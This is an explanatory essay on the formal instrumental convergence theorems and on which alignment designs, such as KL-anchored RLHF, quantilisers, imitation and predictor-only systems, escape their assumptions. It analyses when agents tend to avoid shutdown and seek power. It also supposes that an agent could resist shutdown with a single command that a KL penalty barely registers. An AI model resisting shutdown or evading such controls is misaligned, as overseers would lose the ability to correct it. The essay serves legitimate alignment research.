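# The assumptions behind the instrumental convergence theorems, and which alignment proposals break them

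## What the theorems prove and what they assume

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying switched on. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that sorts parcels have different final goals, but neither can do its work once it is switched off, and both could probably do it better with more computing power. Stephen Omohundro gave an early statement of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", including drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that is present unless the designers explicitly counteract it, so his claim allowed for exceptions.

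Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its present form in 2012. In his account, an aim is convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Sceptics replied that worries about AI seeking power attribute human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, cited in later work as 2021). They proved that, in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, for agents that care only about the long run, to avoid shutdown. The theorems apply to a real AI system only if their exact definitions of "optimal" and "most" fit it.

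### States, rewards and options

Turner and colleagues model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has finite sets of states and actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier events matter only if the current state records them. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function, written R, represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. The theorems keep the rest of the MDP fixed and consider all the reward functions that one could add to it.

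A policy is a rule that fixes an action for each state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much, and with γ = 0.99, about nine-tenths as much. The value of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every starting state.

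A 1-cycle is a state where some action keeps the agent in that state. For example, the middle of a room is a 1-cycle if a robot can idle there, even though it can also walk away. A terminal state is a 1-cycle that no action can leave, and MDPs usually represent shutdown this way. After shutdown, the robot's policy no longer makes any difference.

The least familiar piece of vocabulary is the visit distribution. Fix a starting state and a policy, and let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of being in each state after zero, one, two and more steps. The visit distribution is the discounted sum

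f(γ) = p₀ + γ·p₁ + γ²·p₂ + …

A policy's visit distribution, f, records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. The policy's value is f · r, the sum of each state's entry in f multiplied by that state's reward. Because f depends only on the environment and the policy, and r depends only on the goal, one can hold f fixed and vary r. The set of all visit distributions available from a state s, written F(s), formally represents the agent's options at s. An optimal agent picks the member of F(s) with the largest f · r.

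If s is a terminal state, F(s) has one member, which puts all the time on s. Now suppose the agent is at a state L, where it can stay or step to a neighbour M that always sends it back. F(L) then has two members, one that puts all the time on L and one that splits it between L and M. If the agent can stay for good in either of two states, alternating between them is never better than staying in the one with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call options like this dominated, and their theorems can ignore them.

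### An example with three outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use a small example from the maze game Pac-Man. The player's character starts at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him, which represents shutdown. If he goes right, he reaches a junction where he picks either a cherry or an apple. All three outcomes are terminal. Five states are enough to model this: the start, the junction, shutdown, cherry and apple.

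The utilities of the outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to share them out:

| Arrangement | Shutdown | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | shutdown |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | shutdown |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

An agent that maximises the utility of its final outcome goes left under two of the arrangements and right, where it survives, under the other four. Survival is optimal more often because two of the three outcomes are on the right, not because any arrangement adds a bonus for being alive.

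### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, a view with some standing in philosophy, where it goes by the name of the dispositional view. The optimal value V\*(s, γ) under a reward function R measures how well an agent at s could do if R were its goal. Averaging over many reward functions measures how well it could do across many goals. With two corrections, that average is their formal measure, which they write in capitals:

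POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If the six arrangements in the three-outcome example have equal weight and the start and junction carry no reward, the agent's average utility at shutdown is 5. At the junction it gets the better of cherry and apple, which is 10 in four arrangements and 5 in two, for an average of 25/3, or about 8.3. Both averages hold at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

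Turner and colleagues work through a similar case in which each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has POWER 1/2, the expected value of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to a second state and stay there, the first state has POWER 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. The state L described earlier falls in between, with POWER close to 7/12 for a far-sighted agent, because even when its neighbour M has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step.

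All of these numbers depend on the distribution over goals. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. It is therefore of little use to know that one state is more powerful than another without knowing which distributions this holds for.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues address this difficulty with orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made by reshuffling its rewards among the states. The six rows of the table form one orbit. The utilities 7, 7 and 1 generate a different orbit with only three members, because swapping the two sevens changes nothing.

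An inequality holds for most reward functions, in their sense, when in every orbit at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy its opposite strictly. In symbols, f₁ ≥most f₂ means that for every reward function R,

#{R′ in the orbit of R : f₁(R′) > f₂(R′)} ≥ #{R′ in the orbit of R : f₁(R′) < f₂(R′)}

Each member counts once, however likely or unlikely anyone is to write it down.

Strictly, the definition reshuffles probability distributions over reward functions. A single reward function is a distribution with all its weight on that function, so the theorems do not require uncertainty about the agent's goal. If instead each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, reshuffling changes nothing. The orbit then has only one member, so a result that holds for "most" members holds for the original distribution over reward functions.

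"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary English, since an even split satisfies it. Each theorem therefore includes a further condition under which the reverse inequality fails, so at least one orbit has a strict majority.

The definition also covers rearrangements of rewards over all the states, not only over final outcomes. Five different rewards can be assigned to the example's five states in 120 ways. If only the final outcome counts, shutdown beats both fruits in 40 of these and loses to at least one in 80. The six-row table gives the same proportions, so the full table isn't needed.

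### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* compares two actions, a and a′, at the same state s. Suppose that the options open after a include a relabelled copy of the options open after a′. More exactly, there is a permutation φ of the states, one that exchanges some states in pairs and leaves the rest alone, and it turns every visit distribution available after a′ into one available after a. This condition is the environmental symmetry on which everything else depends. When it holds,

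P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal), for every γ from 0 to 1,

and the same relation holds between the POWER of the states to which a leads and the POWER of the states to which a′ leads. For a single reward function the probability P is either 1 or 0, and the line reduces to a count of orbit members.

The proposition's claim about POWER requires that the agent cannot return to s after taking a′. Its claim about optimality requires that, from s, the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by immediately taking one of those actions, or an action with identical effects. If a also gives the agent an option outside the copy, and that option is the unique best one for some reward function, then the reverse inequalities fail for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

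A robot crossing a room with a vase in it illustrates the result. Smashing the vase removes options and adds none, so optimal policies tend not to smash it straight away. Alexander Turner gave an everyday example on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. Before going shopping, you can ring a friend to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. Asking for a lift leaves you every option you would have after ending the friendship, plus the lift.

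Turner described the requirement in the same interview as "pretty delicate". A visit distribution records when the agent is in each state, so the copy must match in timing and probabilities as well as in the number of options. The three-outcome example fails this requirement because shutdown is one step from the start and each fruit is two steps away, so no relabelling turns the left-hand option into a right-hand one. Proposition 6.9 therefore does not apply to the example, and the conclusion about survival needs a different theorem.

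### Avoiding shutdown

Theorem 6.13 and its Corollary 6.14 avoid the problem of timing by considering only agents for which timing doesn't matter. Such an agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is the limiting case γ = 1. This average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, so rewards earned before it settles into its long-run behaviour have no effect. These shares form its recurrent state distribution, the limit of (1 − γ) · f(γ) as γ goes to 1. The distribution puts weight 1 on a terminal state if the agent ends there, or one-half on each of two states if the agent ends up alternating between them.

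For the theorem, take two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from s, and call them A and B. Suppose that B contains a relabelled copy of A. Suppose also that the other destinations which could be uniquely best involve none of the states that figure in A or B. Then, for the average-reward agent,

P(some member of B is optimal) ≥most P(some member of A is optimal)

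The corollary applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle, x. Here A contains only x, and B contains every other destination the agent can reach. If the agent can be sure of reaching at least one other 1-cycle, swapping that 1-cycle with x gives the copy that the theorem requires. So most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere other than x. If there is a third such 1-cycle, the reverse claim, that most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up in x, is false.

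The corollary does not by itself show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, because it concerns where an agent stays, and an agent may pass through a 1-cycle without staying. For example, an average-optimal robot tends not to stay in the exact centre of the room forever, but it may well cross the centre. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, however, so if its optimal destination lies elsewhere, it must never enter that state. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments where shutdown is a terminal state.

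"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses Pac-Man as an example. A player about to meet a ghost can reach only a frozen "game over" screen by going left, but thousands of other long-run outcomes by going elsewhere, so going left tends not to be average-optimal. This result covers arbitrary reward functions on the game's states, most of which don't resemble the usual score.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner about a version of the game in which every way of finishing shows the same final screen. Turner agreed that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. If dying now and dying on level 53 lead to the same state, a reward function cannot assign them different rewards. The theorem depends on the number of distinct long-run outcomes in the model, so its conclusion can change with a modelling choice that most people would think trivial.

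These results also hold at exactly γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding result for optimality to future work.

### The swap argument

The paper's appendix contains dozens of lemmas, but the core of the proof is short. In arrangement 1 of the table, shutdown has utility 10 and cherry has 5, so shutdown is best. Exchanging those two numbers gives arrangement 3, in which cherry is best. The same exchange turns arrangement 2 into arrangement 4. Each arrangement that makes shutdown best therefore has a partner that makes survival best, and no two of them share a partner, so survival is best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown.

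The general version replaces "shutdown" with the options open after action a′, and "cherry" with the options open after action a. V(a; R) is the value of the best option open after a when the reward function is R.

1. Suppose that under R the optimal choice is a′ and not a, so that V(a′; R) > V(a; R).
2. By the environmental symmetry, the options open after a include a copy, under φ, of the options open after a′.
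3. Let φR be the reward function in which each state carries the reward that its partner under φ had in R.
4. Then V(a; φR) ≥ V(a′; R) > V(a; R) ≥ V(a′; φR), so under φR the action a beats a′.
5. Different reward functions have different partners. Every orbit therefore has at least as many members that make a optimal over a′ as members that do the reverse.

Line 4 is the key step. The first inequality holds because whatever the agent could earn after a′ under R, it can earn after a under φR by following the copy. The middle inequality repeats line 1. The last holds because φ exchanges states in pairs, so applying it twice changes nothing. Whatever the agent could earn after a′ under φR, it could therefore earn after a under R. With arrangement 1 as R and the shutdown–cherry exchange as φ, the line reads 10 ≥ 10 > 5 ≥ 5.

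The side conditions are needed because in most states the agent has actions other than a and a′, and swapping rewards might make one of those the best. Proposition 6.9 rules this out by requiring that no other action leads to the states involved. Theorem 6.13 requires that the remaining destinations not include those states. Under either condition, the swap doesn't change the value of any other option.

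One swap guarantees only that survival is best in at least as many arrangements as shutdown. The example has a second swap, of shutdown with apple, which turns arrangement 1 into 6 and arrangement 2 into 5. The partners under the two swaps do not overlap, so survival is best in at least twice as many arrangements as shutdown, which matches the four against two in the table. Turner and Tadepalli proved the general rule that n swaps whose partners never overlap give at least n times as many orbit members on the larger side. They derived it from retargetability, a property of many decision procedures besides optimal choice. For an agent that maximises final utility, with 99 survival outcomes, one shutdown outcome and no ties, shutdown is best in one arrangement out of a hundred.

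### Three different claims

People discussing instrumental convergence often conflate three claims that need separate support: that power helps with most goals, that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, and that the agents people build will seek power.

The claim that power helps with most goals compares positions. An agent at the junction can do better on average than an agent at shutdown, and POWER measures the difference. This comparison alone doesn't establish whether moving to the stronger position is worthwhile.

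The definition of POWER is not enough to show that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4, from which the agent can reach every available destination. Another leads to a state with POWER 2/3, from which it can reach all but one. With independent uniform rewards, the action that leads to less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. On AXRP, Turner compared this to a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Gaining access to that spot would increase the person's power, but few people would spend time on it because nearly everyone wants to go somewhere else. POWER reflects the mean of what an agent could achieve, while the count of reward functions that favor an action behaves more like a median. The two measures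 agree when one side of a choice contains a copy of the other and the agent cannot later switch sides, as is usually the case with shutdown.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine a similar claim. He supposes that an agent's intrinsic desires are random and works out which choices instrumental rationality favours. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's present desires. Like the theorems, his result concerns what rationality recommends across many possible goals.

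No theorem in this group establishes the prediction about agents that people actually build. Turner and colleagues write that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, and they conjecture that optimal policies at discount rates near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they add that their results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they have no formal account of when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from anyone else. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that the paper by itself should not significantly change people's views about real-world AI risk, because it deals with optimal policies and with agents that observe everything.

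His caution seems right. Turning the count of orbit members into a forecast requires knowing two things the proof does not address: which goals designers are likely to specify, and whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers specified. The proof also rests on assumptions about how the agent chooses, what the environment offers and what form a goal can take.

### Where each assumption enters

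The line numbers in the table refer to the five-line proof above.

| Assumption | Where it enters | In the three-outcome example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses optimally | Line 1: the agent takes whichever action has the higher V | The agent always picks the outcome worth 10, however small the margin |
| Survival offers a larger copy of what shutdown offers | Line 2: the options after a include a copy of the options after a′ | Cherry is the copy of shutdown, and apple makes the survival side larger |
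| The agent looks far ahead | Line 2, as Corollary 6.14 applies it: one terminal state is a copy of another only if the time taken to reach it has no weight | Shutdown is one step away and each fruit is two |
| Any state can have any reward | Line 3: φR must itself be a reward function that the agent could have | Moving the 10 from shutdown to cherry gives another permissible goal |
| Most reward functions are a guide to likely ones | After line 5: the proof counts orbit members, and only a further premise turns the count into a probability | Four out of six is a two-thirds chance only if the survival rows together carry two-thirds of the probability |
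| The agent has one known, fixed and complete ranking of outcomes | Lines 1 and 4: a single R gives every option a value, and the agent acts on that R throughout | Each outcome has one utility, which the agent knows and which never changes |
| A trained agent pursues its reward | No line: it enters when someone reads "optimal for R" as "what training on R produces" | Rewarding an agent for cherries in training need not produce an agent whose goal is cherries |

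## The assumption that the agent chooses optimally

The first line of the swap proof assumes that the agent takes whichever action has the higher value, however small the margin. No real system is that reliable, since trained networks make mistakes and language models usually pick their next word partly at random. The theorems can still apply to such systems. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the swap argument needs only a much weaker property than optimality, which they call retargetability, and that many careless, random and even perverse ways of choosing have it. To escape the theorems, an alignment proposal therefore has to make the agent's choice hard to redirect, not just less than optimal.

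### Retargetability

A decision procedure takes a goal parameter θ and returns a choice. In the three-outcome example, θ is the list of utilities, but it could also be the reward settings of a training algorithm. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, here shutdown and the two fruits respectively. The probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in A when its parameter is θ is f(A | θ), and θ favours A when f(A | θ) > f(B | θ). The set of parameters under consideration is Θ.

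Under Definition 3.5, f is n-fold retargetable from A to B if one can find n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ for each orbit that meet the following conditions. For every θ in the orbit that belongs to Θ and favours A,

1. each reshuffled parameter φᵢ·θ favours B;
2. each φᵢ·θ belongs to Θ;
3. φᵢ·θ and φⱼ·θ′ are different parameters whenever i ≠ j, where θ′ is any member of the same orbit that also belongs to Θ and favours A.

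Theorem 3.6 then states that, in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

The proof works by counting. Suppose that k members of an orbit favour A. The permutation φ₁ maps them to k different parameters, since a permutation never maps two parameters to the same one. These all favour B, by condition 1, and lie in Θ, by condition 2. The permutation φ₂ yields another k, and so on up to φₙ. Condition 3 rules out overlap between these sets, so at least n × k members favour B. For the maximiser in the example, k and n are both 2, which gives the four arrangements that favour survival.

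This argument doesn't require the procedure to be good at getting what θ rewards. An agent that minimises its utility also passes the test, because it picks shutdown in the two arrangements where shutdown is worth 0 and survives in the other four.

The word "retargetable" can mislead, because the conditions apply only to parameters that favour A. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes uniformly at random doesn't depend on θ, and it avoids shutdown two times in three. No parameter favours shutdown, so the conditions hold trivially. A rule that always picks shutdown doesn't depend on θ either, but it fails condition 1 because reshuffling the utilities never changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli call this rule "stubborn".

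### Noisy and half-hearted choosers

Proposition A.11, in the supplement to Turner and Tadepalli's paper, lists procedures that pass whenever B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the whole menu of options unchanged. The list includes maximisers, minimisers, agents that draw a few options at random and keep the best, and satisficers, which pick at random among all the options that reach some threshold of utility. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are both good enough, so a satisficer always survives in the two arrangements where shutdown is worth 0 and survives half the time in the other four, which means no arrangement favours shutdown.

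A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(utility/T), where T is a temperature. It nearly always picks the best outcome when T is low, and picks almost at random when T is high. This is a common model of an agent that tends towards better options but makes errors. In the example, the agent's chance of survival depends on the utility of shutdown, which takes each of its three possible values in two arrangements.

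| Temperature | Survival if shutdown is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 | Arrangements that favour survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | over 0.999 | 4 of 6 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 6 of 6 |

At temperature 1, the same number of arrangements favour survival as for a perfect maximiser. At temperature 12 all six do, even those in which shutdown is the best outcome, because the combined probability of choosing either fruit is higher than the probability of choosing shutdown. The change happens at a temperature of about 10.4. The average probability of survival over the six arrangements is two-thirds at every temperature, because the chooser treats the three outcomes alike and each outcome receives the rewards 10, 5 and 0 equally often. Noise spreads the same total more evenly across the arrangements.

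Noise in single moves has a different effect from noise in the choice of outcome. A player who tosses a coin at the fork goes left, and dies, half the time, and one who tosses a coin at every junction of a dangerous maze will not last long. Turner and Tadepalli compare choosing moves at random to turning a steering wheel at random, and choosing outcomes at random to driving to a randomly chosen destination. The same distinction applies to goals. Suppose an agent has five possible first moves and only one of them keeps it alive. A procedure that can be retargeted across moves, but not across their consequences, will favour the four deadly moves under most parameters. Turner and Tadepalli find such procedures less worrying but less useful, since people mostly want AI systems for the outcomes they bring about.

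Theorem A.13 in the supplement explains why the list is so varied. It covers every procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Under such a procedure, swapping the utilities of shutdown and a cherry also swaps their probabilities of being chosen. A design can therefore escape the count through its choice rule only if something other than utility influences the choice.

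### Learners that cannot leave the first room

Incompetence is one such influence. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game where the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets in a temple full of traps. They consider reward functions that assign a value to each kind of item the player holds on the final screen, and ask whether training would produce an agent that leaves the first room.

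That room contains only a key. For an agent that maximises such a reward perfectly, the key's value can be swapped with that of a sword, a torch or an amulet from elsewhere, so leaving is optimal under at least three times as many arrangements of positive item values as staying. A learning algorithm has to find these items first. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on the game because it never reached the key, and the other items lie beyond a door that the key opens. Since DQN never finds any of the items, changing their values doesn't affect its behaviour. It stays in the first room under every setting, just as the stubborn rule picks shutdown under every arrangement.

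A learner that can explore three more rooms behaves differently. If some set of values makes it stay with the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword makes it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm published in 2021, can find distant rooms and remember how to return to them, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable. Their case rests on published scores and argument rather than new training runs, and both algorithms are now dated, but the pattern they identified is still relevant. A good training method lets developers target many different tasks, so progress in training tends to increase retargetability.

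Turner and Tadepalli applied the same reasoning to shutdown. In 2022 they wrote that training an agent was not dangerous at the time, because agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay active against their designers' wishes. They acknowledged that this protection weakens as learners improve, so an alignment proposal cannot rely on it. A proposal must influence the agent's choice in a way that still works when the agent is competent.

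### Anchoring the choice to a base policy

Most proposals that break the optimality assumption use a base policy for this purpose, meaning some existing pattern of behaviour that the designers regard as fairly safe. The agent may improve on the base policy but pays for departing from it. The best-known version comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation is to choose the policy π that maximises

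E[ r(y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an output, r(y) is its reward, and π₀ is the base policy, often the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from π. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. According to the textbook, the penalty is used because a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit errors in the reward model.

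The policy that solves this problem has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as a base policy tilted towards high reward. It is also a Boltzmann chooser with temperature β, except that it weights each option by its base probability. This breaks the symmetry, because the base probabilities of shutdown and cherry don't change when the two options exchange utilities.

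Suppose the base policy accepts shutdown with probability 0.99 and reaches each fruit with probability 0.005. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The last column gives the agent's average utility over the six arrangements. A perfect maximiser would average 10, and the base policy averages 5.

| β | Survival if shutdown is worth 10 | If worth 5 | If worth 0 | Arrangements that favour survival | Average utility |
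|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0 of 6 | 6.5 |
| 1 | under 0.001 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 2 of 6 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | under 0.001 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | 4 of 6 | 9.98 |

The base policy makes shutdown 198 times as likely as either fruit. In the formula, this has the same effect as adding β × ln 198, or about 5.3β, to the utility of shutdown. At β = 2 the bonus is 10.6, which outweighs even a fruit worth 10 when shutdown is worth nothing. At β = 1 it is 5.3, enough to make up a gap of 5 but not one of 10. At β = 0.5 it is only 2.6, and the count returns to the maximiser's four to two. The good result in the middle row, nine-tenths of the attainable utility with only two arrangements that favour survival, depends entirely on the size of the utilities, because doubling every utility has the same effect as halving β.

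The anchor still breaks ties however small β becomes, as long as it is above zero. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how policies depend on rewards, describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that picks, among equally good policies, the one closest to the base model. Suppose the utilities are 10, 10 and 0, which can be assigned to the three outcomes in three ways. Shutdown ties for best in two of these, and there the anchored agent prefers it to the tied fruit by 198 to 1 at any β above zero. The agent therefore favors shutdown in two of the three arrangements, and the theorem's conclusion fails for this orbit. At exactly β = 0 this preference for shutdown disappears because, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective then doesn't include the base model.

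### KL penalties in practice

Such an anchor would hold in a deployed system only if developers kept β high, and recent practice suggests they may not. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two training efforts from 2025 that used no KL penalty. One scaled up reasoning performance with rule-based rewards. The other removed the penalty from training on long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. The same paper calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can go in optimizing a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward.

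Developers who keep the anchor still have a reason to loosen it, because it can hurt performance. *ARMOR* (2026) examines KL penalties once over-optimisation sets in, when further training starts to worsen performance on held-out problems. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematical language model to its peak, then continued training with a penalty. Performance deteriorated rapidly when they anchored the model to the original base model, so they moved the anchor to the best checkpoint so far. They still found a trade-off, and at β = 1.0 the penalty applied to all departures from the checkpoint alike.

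Moving the anchor gradually undoes the protection. If an agent trains to the optimum at β = 2, then does so again with the result as its new base policy, it ends up with the same policy as after a single round at β = 1, because the two factors of exp(r/2) multiply to exp(r). Four rounds are equivalent to one at β = 0.5. In the example, the number of arrangements that favour survival would rise from none after one round to two after the second and four after the fourth, even though each round used the strongest penalty in the table. ARMOR's experiments don't concern shutdown, but a developer who re-anchors to the latest good model to improve performance gets more optimisation in total than a single round at the same β would give.

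The penalty also measures distance in a way that has little to do with consequences. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a small lemma about models that earn reward for agreeing with the majority of their own sampled answers. The KL penalty adds up over all the tokens (roughly, the words) of an output, while the reward depends only on the final answer. Training therefore favours changing the few tokens of the answer and leaving the reasoning before it almost unchanged. An AI agent might similarly resist shutdown with one short command in a long and otherwise normal transcript, for which the penalty could be small. This extrapolates from the lemma, which concerns reasoning traces and their answers, but the arithmetic is general. Making an output certain when its base probability is p incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/p). If the output were a thousand times rarer, the penalty would rise by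 only 6.9β.

An anchor can also preserve unwanted behaviour. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that if the base policy has some chance of bad outputs, the optimal KL-penalised policy does too. Pushing that chance lower also lowers the score on the penalised objective. In the paper's account, this loss grows with the strength of the safety requirement, and only a good base policy keeps it small.

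### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter kind of anchor, the quantiliser, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantiliser ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what the base policy might do. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. A quantiliser built on human behaviour would hardly ever seize control of resources to finish a task if people hardly ever would.

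Proposition A.11 covers quantilisers whose base distribution makes every outcome equally likely, and these are as retargetable as a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to any base distribution in which each survival outcome is at least as likely as each shutdown outcome. If they are right, the theorem fails to cover a quantiliser only when its base distribution favours shutdown.

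A quantiliser never picks an action with more than 1/q times its base probability, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. In the illustration, where the base policy survives with probability 0.01, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 survives with probability at most 0.1, whatever the utilities are. KL penalties set no such limit, because a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty for favouring any action to which the base policy gives nonzero probability.

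A q large enough to stop the agent from favouring survival also makes the agent less useful. With q = 0.1, no arrangement favours survival, but the agent's average utility is only 5.3, barely above the base policy's 5. With q = 0.015, two arrangements favour survival and the average is 7.2. With q = 0.005, the agent always gets the best outcome, worth 10, and the count is back at four to two. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that a quantiliser approaches the best action that the base distribution allows as q shrinks to zero. More optimisation restores retargetability in this design too, and the designers can detect this only if they know how q compares with the base probability of the behaviour they fear.

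Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks whose stated reward differed from what the designer wanted: a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Reinforcement learning exploited the stated reward in all three, and the quantilisers did better at what the designer wanted. One quantiliser, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These experiments are small and old, and they leave doubt about how much a quantiliser improves on the behaviour it starts from.

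According to MIRI's announcement, Taylor also found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilises each step separately, the factor of 1/q can apply at every step, so ten steps with q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilising over whole plans avoids this but requires a base distribution over whole plans, which is much harder to obtain. One rough method is to sample n plans from a model of human behaviour and keep the best. No plan can then become more than n times as likely as under the model, but drawing thousands of samples for each decision takes a lot of compute. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called how to train a quantiliser an open problem.

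### Imitation

An agent that copies the base policy is the extreme case of both designs, with q = 1 or with β so large that reward no longer matters. Changing the reward has no effect on a pure imitator, so the swap argument does not apply. Whether the imitator accepts shutdown depends on whom it imitates. If the base policy in the example instead put probability 0.01 on shutdown and 0.495 on each fruit, the imitator would favour survival in all six arrangements, and so would a KL-anchored agent at β = 2. Anchoring an agent to a base policy that resists shutdown therefore makes it favour survival more often than it would without the anchor.

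Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that human text is a base of this kind. People have goals, try to stay alive and sometimes deceive others to get what they want, so a model that learns to continue their writing can learn to do the same. The sort of person it imitates depends on the context, and developers cannot anticipate every context people will use it in.

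Context also provides a new way to redirect the choice. Bengio and colleagues describe putting a goal into the input text and having the model write what a person with that goal would have written. The prompt then serves as θ. Definition 3.5 does not restrict what kind of parameter θ is, so a language model that ignores reward at the time of use may still be retargetable through its instructions. If the prompt "get the cherry" leads the model to keep the player alive and the prompt "shut down" leads it to go left, the swap is possible again, and it is more complete the better the model follows instructions.

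Bengio and colleagues doubt the usual objection to imitation, that a copy can be no more capable than the original. A language model learns from a vast number of people, can search through options faster than any of them, and can run as many copies that exchange information quickly. These advantages make imitation both more useful and less safe than it first appears.

### Predictors without goals

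Bengio and colleagues go further in their own proposal and try to remove the goal. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts: a world model that generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. A language model, by contrast, estimates how likely someone is to write a statement. The proposal is a research plan, and its short-term aim is a guardrail for other AI systems.

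Their definition of goal-directedness fits the theorems closely. They call an agent goal-directed if it breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference. It would acquire one if its designers arbitrarily gave errors about one class twice the weight. In the three-outcome example, a predictor could report how likely the player is to end up with the cherry. That report doesn't use a list of utilities, so there are none to reshuffle, and the predictor doesn't choose to bring about any of the three outcomes.

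The drawback is that a system that only answers questions leaves the acting to someone else. Bengio and colleagues argue that much of the benefit would remain. They propose using the system's predictions to design scientific experiments, and using its estimates of the probability of harm to decide whether another AI system may carry out an action. Such a guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so it would be an expensive addition to an agent that many developers would rather run alone.

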